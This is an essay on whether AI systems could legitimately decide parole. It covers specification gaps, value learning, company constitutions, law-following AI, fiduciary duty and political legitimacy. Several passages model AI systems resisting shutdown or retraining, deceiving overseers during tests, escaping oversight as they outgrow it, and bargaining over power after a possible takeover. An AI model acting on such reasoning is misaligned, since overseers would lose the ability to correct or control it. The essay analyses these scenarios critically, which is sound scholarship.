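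Both of Moor's tests are hard to apply to parole. We can check whether a released man commits another crime, but not what a man who stayed in prison would have done, so a system that refused everyone would have no recorded mistakes.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge must lack justifications for its decisions. Even if a system could accurately predict how a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations between features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, while a valid judicial decision has to rest on reasons. The system might add well-stated reasons to its prediction, but on this view the decision would not rest on them.

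The objection is serious for Moor, and more so now than in 1979. A program that produced a superb justification then would have been astonishing, and competence might have been the best explanation for it. A current language model can write equally polished justifications for releasing a prisoner and for keeping him. But human judges have a similar problem. If courts recite thirteen factors and use two, much of what they write doesn't explain their decisions either. A better test than reading the reasons would be to change the fact they cite and see whether the decision changes. If the system cites a prison-yard fight as its reason for refusing parole, it should decide differently on an otherwise identical file without the fight. Passing this test doesn't require any particular inner workings, and some parole boards might fail it.

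### The one decision Moor would forbid

Competence alone doesn't determine what computers should be allowed to decide. Moor looked for a general rule and rejected three plausible ones.

He first rejected a rule that computers should never make decisions people want to make themselves. He saw its appeal, since a computer that chose which shoe you put on first in the morning would only make your life worse. But if a computer made certain medical decisions far better than doctors, the lives saved would outweigh anybody's pleasure in deciding. He also rejected a rule that computers should never make decisions people make more competently. Some work, such as prolonged space travel, is so boring or dangerous that sparing people from it might be worth somewhat poorer decisions.

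The maxim Moor found most reasonable was that people should always be able to override a computer. He challenged it by imagining computers that drove cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers cause, and an accident rate that soared whenever people took back the wheel. That would be a persuasive reason to stop people from overriding the computers. The example works because everyone in the car wants to arrive alive and everyone can recognize a crash. Nobody could show nearly as conclusively that human overrides made parole decisions worse, because people would disagree about which overrides were mistakes. So Moor's argument does little to justify a parole system that nobody can overrule.

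Moor accepted one prohibition, which was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or the priorities among them. He argued that we judge everything else by these norms and have no further goals by which to judge a change to them. A computer that decided to promote the welfare of computers at the expense of human welfare would no longer be working for our ends. Moor thought we would lose little by this prohibition, because people rarely change their basic values anyway.

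Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that nobody can keep Moor's prohibition, because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined in computer decision making. Suppose a legislature does as Moor wishes and tells a parole system to respect both public safety and a prisoner's reform. The system still has to decide whether ten years of good conduct outweigh a violent crime at nineteen, and whether a prisoner who refuses a class because he can't read has failed to reform. After ten thousand such decisions, the state has a detailed ranking of safety against reform that no person chose.

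People could enforce Moor's rule if it only meant stopping a computer from openly replacing human welfare with some other goal. But Moor also reserved the priorities among our values for human beings, and there Johnson seems to be right, since any decision that trades one value against another sets a priority. *What machines shouldn't do* argues similarly that machines should not be in a position to change our values, and that a machine that makes evaluations is already in that position. If the parole system consistently rewards certificates over quiet kindness to other prisoners, then prisoners, their lawyers and eventually the public may come to equate reform with earning certificates.

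Moor thought the prohibition was not enough by itself. The computers he had in mind are not persons and have no moral or legal responsibility, so he thought people had a continuing duty to ask how anyone had shown that a computer was competent and why, given our values, it should decide instead of a person. He gave the example of a company that announces a computer has decided to lay off 20 percent of its employees, when the computer only identified the 20 percent with the least seniority. He worried that economic pressure would discourage people from asking these questions. If Johnson is right, people would also have to ask about the priorities in ordinary decisions, and keep asking after the system was in use.

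### Why a stated goal leaves gaps

Even a legislature that wanted to fix every priority in advance would have trouble doing it. Suppose it notices that a system told only to minimize new crimes would release nobody, so it orders the system to release the 40 of every 100 eligible prisoners who will have the fewest new convictions in the state within three years.

In one group of 100 people, 20 are gravely ill, and 2 percent of them would commit a new crime. Another 20 face deportation on release, and 30 percent of them would commit a crime abroad, but no conviction would appear in the state's records. Another 40 have spent years working and taking classes, and 15 percent of them would reoffend. The remaining 20 are more dangerous. For simplicity, each person who reoffends commits one crime, and the state detects every crime committed on its territory.

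The system releases the ill and the deportees, who are expected to have 0.4 recorded convictions in total. A board that released the 40 prisoners who had worked to reform would expect 6, so the system does fifteen times better by the law's measure. Yet the people it releases would commit 6.4 crimes, compared with 6 for those the board would release, and every healthy prisoner with a right to stay in the country has learned that effort is useless. The system did exactly what the law required, but no legislator wanted these results.

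The legislature could add clauses about crimes abroad and about rewarding effort, but each amendment would fix only a gap that somebody had noticed. The amended system might favor prisoners whose home counties have few police, if undetected crimes don't count.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield (2019) compare an AI system's goal to an employment contract. Economists and lawyers have long known that contracts are incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee everything and writing down all that they do foresee costs too much. If a contract rewards only the part of a job that is easy to measure, the worker has reason to neglect the rest.

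Most contracts work anyway, because shared norms and the law supply the terms they omit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because he would know that his employer would object, that a court might make him pay and that other people would think badly of him. A new parole board member who received the legislature's badly written instruction would likewise understand that nobody meant her to fill the quota with dying prisoners.

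People get by with very incomplete statements of their values, but only because the listener can fill in the rest. This helps the position in one way, because nobody needs to write a complete list before delegating a decision, but it also means that the listener has always needed more than the words.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the more drastic claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that leaving out even one important value could lose almost everything worthwhile about the future. He imagined a mind with nearly all human values but no boredom, so it has no wish to avoid doing the same thing over and over. It might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. That experience would contain most of what people value, but a future spent repeating it would be worthless to us.

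The fragility argument depends on the mind having enormous power to arrange the world and using all of it. A slightly wrong goal does little damage if the mind pursuing it has little power. People also live reasonably well under officials whose values differ from theirs, although Yudkowsky could answer that these officials still share their dislike of boredom and thousands of other values so obvious that nobody thinks to mention them. The parole system can only release a prisoner or refuse, so its worst mistakes are limited, though terrible for some people. The argument is much stronger against a system that sets its own goals, because an omission could spread to everything the system controls.

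### Learning values from people

Current AI developers would say that much of this describes a method they don't use, since their models learn from human writing and from human reactions to the models' output.

D'Amato proposed an early version in 1977. A team of lawyers would enter the facts of every reported case in some area of law, along with which side won. A statistical procedure called regression would find which combinations of facts went with which results and give each new case a score. A positive score would mean that the plaintiff won, a negative score would mean that the defendant won, and a score near zero would mean that the case was close. Nobody would need to enter a rule that the state where an injury happens matters less if it happens on a plane than in a car. If past courts had treated the two differently, the regression would detect the difference.

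D'Amato also saw how this could go wrong. A computer might find that parties with a certain number of letters in their names tend to win, so lawyers would have to remove irrelevant facts by hand. The law would also stop developing, because each new decision would only reflect the old ones. And the computer would lack any information that people had not thought to include. He imagined a patient telling a therapy program that he would feel better if he put botulism germs in the city's water. If the program did not include the word "botulism", it might encourage him. D'Amato wanted to begin with procedural questions, such as which state's law applies, and considered criminal cases the worst place to start.

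Language models learn much about what people want by learning to predict an immense amount of text. They learn, for example, what botulism is and that people would rather not drink it. Developers then commonly add human feedback. People choose the better of two answers to the same request, and a second model learns to give answers scores that predict these choices. In the standard version, if the two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

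This is a good partial reply to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's problem. The norms that fill the gaps in a contract appear throughout human writing, and a model that has learned them can work out that the legislature didn't want a quota of dying men. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves called for research on building AI that could fill gaps as people do.

But feedback is also an incomplete statement of what people want. Suppose former parole board members compare pairs of written decisions. They will prefer the ones that sound careful and humane, and they cannot see how the prisoner's life would have turned out. A system trained on their choices may learn to write refusals that sound humane. The gap then lies in whatever the people giving feedback failed to notice, which is harder for a critic to point to than a gap in the wording of a law. Learning from past parole decisions also has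 D'Amato's problem, because it would preserve the attitudes of past boards, including the ones their successors would be ashamed of.

A critic in Weizenbaum's tradition will say that AI systems lack something more basic, which is moral knowledge. *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* argues that this would be true even of a system trained on people's moral judgments until it could predict them reliably and combine information more accurately than any person could, because moral knowledge is grounded in relationships and social experiences that artificial agents cannot have.

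This reply faces a dilemma. If the missing knowledge changes how people judge, it leaves traces in their judgments that a good enough learner can pick up. If it never changes a judgment, it is hard to see why a decision needs it. The critic's best response is to point to new cases. A person who understands why cruelty is bad can recognize a form of it that nobody has described before, while a system that has only learned the pattern in experienced people's past judgments may extend that pattern differently. That makes the disagreement partly empirical, as Moor would have wanted, but the decisive tests would need cases unlike anything the system had learned from, and these get harder to find as models are trained on more text.

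### Two companies write their values down

Methods for learning values have not replaced written statements of them. Anthropic and Microsoft have both drafted long documents describing how their models should behave, and both documents emphasize power and human control.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) addresses the company's model, Claude, directly and mostly explains reasons instead of giving orders. Anthropic prefers to cultivate judgment because rules often fail in situations their writers did not anticipate, which is also the problem with incomplete contracts. The document keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for the gravest cases, including one against helping any person or group seize an illegitimate and extreme degree of control over society.

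Anthropic's constitution for Claude notes that people who tried to seize power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers or officials could refuse. If AI systems do that work, this check disappears, so the constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it through a fair process, whether it is still subject to courts, elections or a free press, and whether it is used openly.

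The constitution treats power in Claude's own hands with equal caution. It says that during the current period of AI development, Claude should prioritize not undermining human oversight above its other ethical values. Claude may openly object to something it finds wrong and refuse to take part, but it may not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or resist a shutdown. Anthropic argues that because training is imperfect, a model might have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct the mistake. The constitution also urges extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that could become irrevocable.

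THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must let a task fail if it can complete it only by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it appeared, and plans to guide its models with a revised version from 2027.

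Whether training instills what such documents prescribe is a separate question, as is who has the right to write them. But their content bears on how far the case for stated values can go. Economists' standard remedy for a contract that cannot cover everything is to settle in advance who decides the cases it leaves out. Both companies leave those decisions to humans. They have strong commercial reasons to believe that they can give a model good values, yet they don't want to depend on having succeeded. A parole system whose decisions no official could reverse would abandon that remedy.

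Human control also has drawbacks in such a system. For example, a man coming up for release might have met every requirement except a certificate from a class that the prison stopped offering years ago. A model following Microsoft's draft would not bypass the requirement, and one following Anthropic's might object to it openly but would not deceive anyone to avoid it. The man would stay in prison unless an official had the power to act on the problem.

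## The case that law and duty can do the work of shared values

People already give a good deal of power to strangers whose values they know nothing about. A tenant pays a deposit to a landlord whose politics might appall her, because a court can make him give it back. An employer doesn't need to know a new bookkeeper's values if he can audit the books and dismiss anyone who steals. If law, incentives and the threat of punishment let people trust strangers, perhaps they can let us trust AI systems too, and we needn't worry so much about whether those systems have human values.

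### Choosing a country to live in

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson described asking his students what sort of robots they would like in the future. Most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones. Two dozen experts at a workshop around the same time were mostly willing to accept very capable robots, but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed what matters most. If you had to leave your country and choose another, he argued, you would want a place where people paid for your skills and where you had little reason to fear for your life or property. You wouldn't choose it for having feeble people, or look up their answers to a survey of values.

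Hanson relies on trade under a law that keeps theft and violence in check. Someone who can't take what he wants has to offer something for it, so even a selfish baker feeds the town. Hanson concluded that if robots get what they want mainly by trading, people needn't care much what it is. Shared values can even be a drawback, since robots that shared your love of hiking would crowd the trails. He allowed some exceptions, because robots with votes might overturn the law and very unhappy ones might revolt.

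Once robots become vastly more capable than people, human labor may be worth little, and Hanson compared our position then to retiring abroad. Retirees live on what they own, so they mostly need the locals to respect property. He thought people would be safe if the robots used the same law with us as among themselves, presumably because robbing us would weaken rules the robots also needed. History gives some reason to doubt this, since European settlers in North America and Australia kept careful property law among themselves while they took the land of the people already living there.

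Hanson's argument is about living beside AI systems, whereas the parole system would have power over people, as a judge does. An emigrant who doesn't care what her neighbors value should still care whether the judges would rather apply the law than take a bribe.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, prefers law because outsiders can check rules more easily than values, a reason that does carry over to officials. In its example, it is hard enough to find out whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, and virtually impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks was the best one by some agreed set of values. So we judge companies by whether they break rules, even though we judge friends by their values. An AI system's programmer may know what values she tried to give it, but everyone else has to take her word for it. Similarly, a prisoner's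 lawyer could establish whether the parole system held a hearing within ninety days, but not whether it gave mercy its proper weight. However, a parole board can follow every checkable rule and still decide badly.

### Building obedience in

Hanson wanted law-abiding robots but didn't explain how anyone would get them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. It considers agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. An agent that is loyal to whoever instructs it may be told to commit a crime. The paper uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever it expects this to benefit its principal. It argues that the law should require agents that refuse to break the law, at least in high-stakes work such as government.

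O'Keefe and colleagues contrast two attitudes toward law described in legal philosophy. Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who studies the law only to predict what will happen to him. H.L.A. Hart described people who take an "internal point of view" and treat legal rules as standards for their own conduct, whether or not they find the rules morally right. Holmes's bad man stops at a red light if he sees a police car, while someone with Hart's attitude also stops on an empty road at three in the morning. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can have this attitude, but O'Keefe and colleagues only need it to behave as if it did.

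In one example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a prisoner who must take medicine every day for a month or lose his sight insults a guard. The warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. He could sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state would probably pay. But the statute applies only to a "person", so he couldn't sue an AI warden under it. The medical staff acted on a forged note, and the state may be immune, so he may have nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues would keep AI agents out of such posts until tests showed that they rigorously follow the law. That would make the crime less likely, but a prisoner harmed anyway would still need compensation. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could let people sue the federal government when its AI agents illegally harm them, and a state could do the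 same.

Under this proposal, an AI agent would have legal duties but need not have any rights. It would therefore not become a legal person, a status that some lawmakers want to deny to AI altogether. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) cites Spain's entities without legal personality as an existing parallel. For instance, an estate that no heir has yet accepted can count as a taxpayer under Spanish tax law.

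O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethical values chosen by developers partly because law has a better claim to everyone's obedience. Elected legislatures make statutes and courts settle disputes about them, while ethics has no such procedure. In early 2024, for example, critics accused Google's engineers of imposing their politics after the company's image generator, which it had tuned to show a range of people, drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. The argument for law's better claim is a good one in a working democracy, and O'Keefe and colleagues make it only for a republic. Even there, a law can be harsh. A law-following agent in Louisiana would have turned Calvin Alexander away from his parole hearing, as the human officials did.

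A reader of Hanson's post asked why anyone who could build robots to value obeying the law wouldn't give them other values too. The question is fair, because obeying the law is itself a value that developers would have to instill. A commenter on *Learning societal values from law* objects that getting a system to understand what people want is comparatively easy, and that the lethal difficulty is getting it to care. O'Keefe and colleagues largely concede this, saying that current methods offer no strong guarantee and that AI agents may not follow the law by default. Their proposal offers a public, written target that may be easier to test against, but it isn't clear that obedience is easier to instill than goodness.

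### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect capable AI systems to have goals their makers did not want, and ask what could still keep the peace between those systems and humans. Today an AI system is property. If its goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the owner has strong reason to shut it down or retrain it. The system has reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals once it is off. The owner can foresee this and has reason to act sooner. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Legal penalties would add little deterrence, because the system already expects its owner to shut it down.

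Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. They argue that a right not to be shut down would not secure peace, because AI systems could not count on people to keep honoring it. A contract not to destroy each other would also be worthless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But people could trade computing power to an AI system for, say, a cancer cure. Each exchange would leave both sides better off, and a war would end future exchanges. If those are valuable enough, each side does best to keep the peace as long as the other does. Either side would still do best to attack if the other attacked, so each has to believe that the other will cooperate. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would help to signal this.

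All this requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they would, citing the economic principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is better at everything can gain by hiring others. Suppose an AI system can produce $1,000 worth of research an hour and can maintain servers two and a half times as fast as a person. An hour of human maintenance saves the system 24 minutes, worth $400, so it gains by hiring a person at any wage below $400 an hour. The argument fails if the scarcest resource is something people need to stay alive, such as energy. Keeping the worker alive might then cost the system more than the work is worth.

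Salib and Goldstein think legal duties would be enforceable against AI systems that own property, because courts could fine them. O'Keefe and colleagues want an agent that obeys the law without expecting to gain by it. Salib and Goldstein's scheme would work even on Holmes's "bad man", who obeys only to avoid penalties, which is an advantage if nobody can reliably build the kind of agent O'Keefe and colleagues want.

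These rights do less to recommend an AI system for public office. Salib and Goldstein propose them to prevent violent conflict, and do not argue that they would qualify a system for office. An AI system that decides parole and has a bank account would have a reason to avoid fines, but also a reason to take bribes, which a system that owns nothing lacks. Governments use salaries, audits and prison sentences to discourage human officials from taking bribes, and they also try to appoint people who wouldn't take the money.

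### Trust in something without goodwill

People say trustees, doctors and guardians hold positions of trust partly because those who depend on them cannot check most of what they do. A landlord who holds a deposit has a fairly simple job, but a guardian may manage the whole life of a man with dementia who can't read the accounts and may not remember who the guardian is.

Annette Baier thought that trusting someone means letting them look after something you care about, with some discretion over how to do it, and expecting goodwill from them, so goodwill matters most in such positions. Her example of mere reliance is Kant's neighbors, who could set their clocks by his habits although he didn't keep regular hours for their sake. On this account, nobody can trust a system that has no goodwill, however well it performs. A daughter who hands her father's affairs to an AI guardian without goodwill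 can only rely on it, as Kant's neighbors relied on him.

In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley argued that to trust someone to do something is to believe she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet that commitment. On this view, trust does not depend on goodwill. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you come to count on the leftovers, he does not betray you on the day he eats it all, because he never took on the job of feeding you. If he had promised you lunch, he would have betrayed you, whether he liked you or not. Similarly, a prisoner can trust a lawyer who despises him to file his appeal on time.

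For Hawley, then, the lack of goodwill doesn't settle whether an AI system can be trusted, and we have to ask whether it can have commitments. If an official told a prisoner that the parole decision would come by Friday, that would be a promise. When the parole system says the same thing, the simplest interpretation is that the state has made the promise through the system. A Canadian tribunal took this view in 2024, when it held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares. On that interpretation, the prisoner trusts the state and merely relies on the system. But if the state let nobody overrule the system, it would have no ready way to keep its promise.

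In his 2020 article *In AI We Trust*, Mark Ryan concluded that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He was objecting to a European Union expert group's call for "trustworthy AI". Ryan considered three accounts of trust. AI can satisfy the rational account, which requires only that past performance justify confidence, but Ryan thought this account described reliance rather than trust. AI fails the affective account because it has no feelings towards anyone, and the normative account because nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. Ryan feared that calling AI trustworthy would draw attention away from the responsibility of the people who build and use it.

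Part of Ryan's argument depends on what the law currently allows. If legislatures adopted Salib and Goldstein's proposal, an AI system could sign a contract and pay damages for breaking it. It would then be responsible in roughly the way a company is, and it would be harder to deny that it had commitments of Hawley's kind, though it still wouldn't have goodwill.

Reliance without goodwill may be enough for many purposes, such as crossing a bridge. But engineers can state in advance what load a bridge must carry, while no list of instructions will cover everything a guardian has to deal with. In situations the instructions don't cover, a guardian with goodwill has a reason to keep looking for what would be good for the old man. With an AI guardian, the daughter would have to hope that its training had supplied some substitute for goodwill.

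### What a fiduciary owes

The law places many people in these positions under fiduciary duties, which require them to act for someone else's benefit rather than their own, whether or not they feel any goodwill toward that person. A trustee who dislikes the children whose money he manages owes them the same duties he would if he were fond of them.

The English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726) shows how little a trustee's feelings matter. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have had the lease anyway. It reasoned that few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries if trustees could benefit when a renewal failed.

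Some fiduciary rules are attractive for machines because a court can enforce them without deciding whether the trustee is a good person. An AI trustee could keep the beneficiaries' money separate, refuse side deals and publish its accounts, and a court could check all of it. But courts sometimes do examine a fiduciary's reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Delaware decisions under which a director who intentionally makes a company break the law violates a duty of good faith. If a trustee may choose which of two grandchildren gets a grant, a court will usually let the choice stand, but may undo it if he made it to please a friend. A conscientious trustee could meet this duty without feeling any sympathy for the grandchildren. An AI system could too, but only if the reasons it gave were the ones that determined its choice.

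Duties can exist without punishment, so a system could have one even if nobody can punish or shame it. Foreign diplomats have a legal duty to obey local law, although the host country can generally only expel them, not prosecute them. A court could likewise remove an AI trustee. Compensation doesn't depend on the trustee having feelings either. Courts often make guardians post a bond, so that an insurer pays if money disappears, and an AI guardian's owner could post one too. Trust companies, which have no feelings, have looked after family fortunes since the nineteenth century.

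But a trust company acts through employees, who can lose their jobs and reputations. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the law controls companies partly through the people who run them, for example by requiring directors to watch for lawbreaking and by disqualifying some who break the law. If AI agents replaced all those people, there would still be money to pay for mistakes, but no person would have to answer to the family. That might be acceptable for an investment fund, where money can make up for most losses, but much less so for a guardian who has agreed to the wrong operation. An AI system might carry out a fiduciary's duties very well, but a person or a company run by people should still owe those duties.

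The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent applies the fiduciary idea to the state. According to Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Fox-Decent bases a state's authority on its obligation to its people, not on their consent or its superior knowledge. Rost considers this the theory most open to a limited governing role for AI, because people need not have chosen their fiduciary. But they must be able to end the arrangement, which requires being able to tell when it is failing them.

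### Where the law runs out

In 1882 a teenager in New York named Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his estate and seemed likely to change his mind. The law on wills did not mention murderers. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), most of the judges refused to let Palmer inherit, reasoning that nobody should profit from his own wrong. A dissenting judge replied that the will was valid and that punishing murder was a matter for the criminal law. Experienced judges read the same statutes and disagreed, so an instruction to follow the law would not have told an AI judge how to rule.

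O'Keefe and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem. If an AI agent relied on its own reading of unclear law, it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind governments never come before a court. The agent would also have to ignore some ways of making its prediction come true, such as bribing the judge. The method would be useless for the parole system, since no court could reverse its decisions and it would only be predicting its own behavior. It is also unsettled which laws an agent should follow, and how strictly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records a meeting of more than forty scholars who hoped to make progress on such questions.

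One reply is that judges can fill gaps in the law from the law itself. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used Palmer's case to argue that when statutes don't settle a question, judges rely on principles that are already part of the law, such as the one against profiting from a wrong, rather than on their private values. A language model trained on many judgments will know these principles. But respecting a valid will is also a legal principle, and somebody has to decide which should prevail. A system that does this well has learned values from legal writing, so in hard cases the argument from law depends on the argument that machines can learn values. Parole involves many hard cases because legislatures deliberately leave much of the decision open.

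A defender could also point out that human officials fill gaps in the law with their own values all the time, and the legal system survives. But there are many officials, and they disagree. A prisoner who draws a harsh panel this year may draw a milder one next time. One AI system that decided every case in a state could fill a gap the same way each time, with no colleagues to disagree. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly worry that a single trial judge's ruling could change the behavior of every law-following agent in the country at once. They suggest giving such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random.

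### Those whom nobody can punish

Law restrains only those who can neither overpower its enforcers nor hide from them. Another reader of Hanson's post objected that people's fear is that robots will seize power, and that fair markets have existed only where somebody stopped the powerful from cheating. The reply to Hanson that prefers rules to values also makes an exception: if the first very capable AI system took control of everything almost immediately, its values would probably matter most.

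Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentives they propose would fail with an AI system that needed nothing from humans and could defeat them with almost no losses. They think only an extremely powerful system could win so easily, because wars destroy things that both sides want. In their example, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting would give each side an average of 40 percent of the original resources, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that.

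Now suppose that the AI side has a 95 percent chance of winning. Fighting is worth 76 percent to it and 4 percent to humanity. In general, if the AI side wins with probability *p* and war destroys a share *d*, fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to it and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humanity. These add up to 1 − *d*, so whatever the odds, avoiding war leaves an extra share *d* for the two sides to divide. Salib and Goldstein are right that superior power alone doesn't make war rational. But at 95 percent, a bargain that left humanity with 5 percent of everything would give both sides more than they could expect from fighting, so incentives can keep the peace on terms that few people would call just.

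An AI system that could not win an open conflict might still evade detection. O'Keefe and colleagues expect unlawful behavior to become harder to detect as AI agents get better at deception. Rost argues that legislatures can delegate power to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back. But an agent far more capable than its overseers would understand them better than they understood it. Rost adds that safeguards that normally work independently would then weaken together, because they all depend on overseers being able to see what the agent is doing.

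One response is to preserve the balance of power. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve or copy themselves freely, and would punish violations according to how much they helped a system escape control, even if they had harmed nobody yet. They also suggest preparing ways to leave an attacker worse off, such as a mechanism that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which could deter attacks even if it didn't work every time. O'Keefe and colleagues rely more on design, since an agent that won't break the law doesn't need to be policed. Somebody would still have to verify the design before deployment, and a deceptive agent could behave well during the tests.

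Human rulers also command more force than any court. O'Keefe and colleagues see a safeguard in the soldiers and officials who may refuse to help these rulers, as does Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The parole system would depend on such people too, because it could not open a cell by itself. That protection would weaken if AI agents also replaced the guards.

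## The case that good values would not be enough for legitimate authority

Suppose an AI system that decided parole cases had excellent values and obeyed the law even where no court could force it to. A prisoner who was denied parole could still ask what gave the system the right to decide. People have asked the same question of kings and experts, and many political philosophers think that deciding well is not enough to give someone that right.

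### Lazar's three tests of power

Lazar argues that power over people must be justified even when it benefits them. It limits their freedom, places one party above another, and can take decisions about their shared life away from them. He thinks a full answer to these objections has to justify what the power is for, how its holders use it, and who they are.

The parole system would pass the "what" test if it freed the people who ought to be free and kept only those who were dangerous. The "how" test is about procedure. Those who govern should treat like cases alike, let people understand and challenge their decisions, face review, and risk dismissal for persistent misconduct. The parole system might be more consistent than any parole board, and it gives reasons, but prisoners could not appeal a refusal to anyone who could change it.

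Lazar illustrates the "who" test with the COVID-19 pandemic, when phones could help trace the people an infected person had met. A central database would have helped health officials but threatened privacy. Google and Apple settled the matter for everybody by supporting only a decentralized design. Lazar objects that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, and he leaves open whether the companies weighed privacy and health correctly.

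Lazar thinks alignment helps only with the "what" test. Even a perfectly aligned parole system would leave the prisoner without an appeal and the public without control over an important part of its own government. He thinks it extremely unlikely that an AI system could have proper authority to govern, and compares inviting one to do so to handing power to a "benevolent but capricious human dictator". He therefore urges researchers to stop preparing for aligned systems that rule, and to prevent anyone from deploying them.

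His conclusion is less absolute than this comparison suggests, because it holds only until someone solves the problems of procedure and authority, which he thinks may be unsolvable. He also accepts that a system might do enough good to outweigh the objections to its power, even if those objections remain unanswered. For example, if the parole system halved both new crimes and needless refusals, some people would reasonably accept its defects.

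Patients accept treatment without following their doctors' reasoning, but Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that they have good grounds for trust, because their doctors' interests largely match theirs and evidence can verify whether treatments work. Automated decisions often lack these grounds. For example, a prisoner wants to go home, while the state may mostly want to avoid a scandal. The article also points out that a sound justification for a decision shows only that the decision was permissible, not that whoever made it followed a proper procedure or had any right to make it.

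The "who" test is the hardest to apply to the parole system, because an elected legislature would have chosen that system. Lazar gives only brief reasons for doubting that a legislature could pass its authority to a machine, but other political philosophers offer arguments that he could use.

### Why knowing better does not make one the boss

Moor separated the ability to decide from the power to decide, and the philosopher David Estlund makes a similar distinction. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the conclusion that people should be in charge because they know better. He accepts that political questions can have right answers and that some people know more of them than others do. But he argues that people can reasonably object to any proposed group of expert rulers, because those experts may have biases that nobody has identified. People could make the same objection to an AI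 system trained on past parole decisions.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court drew a distinction close to Estlund's in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk of reoffending, but required warnings about the program's limitations. Rost observes that the ruling let the score inform a sentence but not determine it. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers with very little information. If Estlund is right, even perfect predictions would have justified only consulting the program, not letting it determine sentences.

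Estlund's argument shows that superior knowledge alone does not justify authority, but it leaves open whether something further could complete the justification. He thinks authority can sometimes arise without consent. For example, after a plane crash, a flight attendant who is organizing help for the injured may order an unhurt passenger to assist, and the passenger would be wrong to refuse. Deciding parole is very different from responding to a crash, since a human board is available and there is usually time to use it.

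### The kindly master

In republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, a person can be unfree even if nobody mistreats him. An enslaved man whose master never beats him and lets him go wherever he likes still has to keep his master in a good mood, because the master could withdraw every kindness tomorrow. Philip Pettit concludes that a person is free only if nobody has an unchecked power to interfere with him arbitrarily. He calls living under such a power domination, and thinks that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it equally.

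A software update could make the parole system harsher overnight, even though the system has no moods, and no prisoner could contest the change. Prisoners would probably also try to work out what made it grant parole, much as servants study a master. A prisoner might write three pages about remorse because someone on his wing had heard that long letters worked.

A human parole board with wide discretion dominates prisoners too. Pettit's followers would treat that as a reason to reform the board, for example by adding appeals and narrowing its powers. The same reforms could make an AI parole system acceptable to them, so the argument from domination is a stronger objection to the lack of review than to the use of AI. Rost replies that reform stops working once the domination comes from a gap in ability. An official who cannot tell a good decision from a bad one may be legally able to reverse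 it but unable to use that power sensibly. Parole has probably not reached that point, since a reviewer can read the same file as the AI.

### Reasons people can assess and equality they can see

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. He thought officials must be able to justify their use of that power by what he called public reason, meaning considerations that every citizen can assess. He applied this requirement to the fundamentals of government and did not expect everyone to agree with every ruling. But a system for deciding who goes free is close enough to those fundamentals for the requirement to matter.

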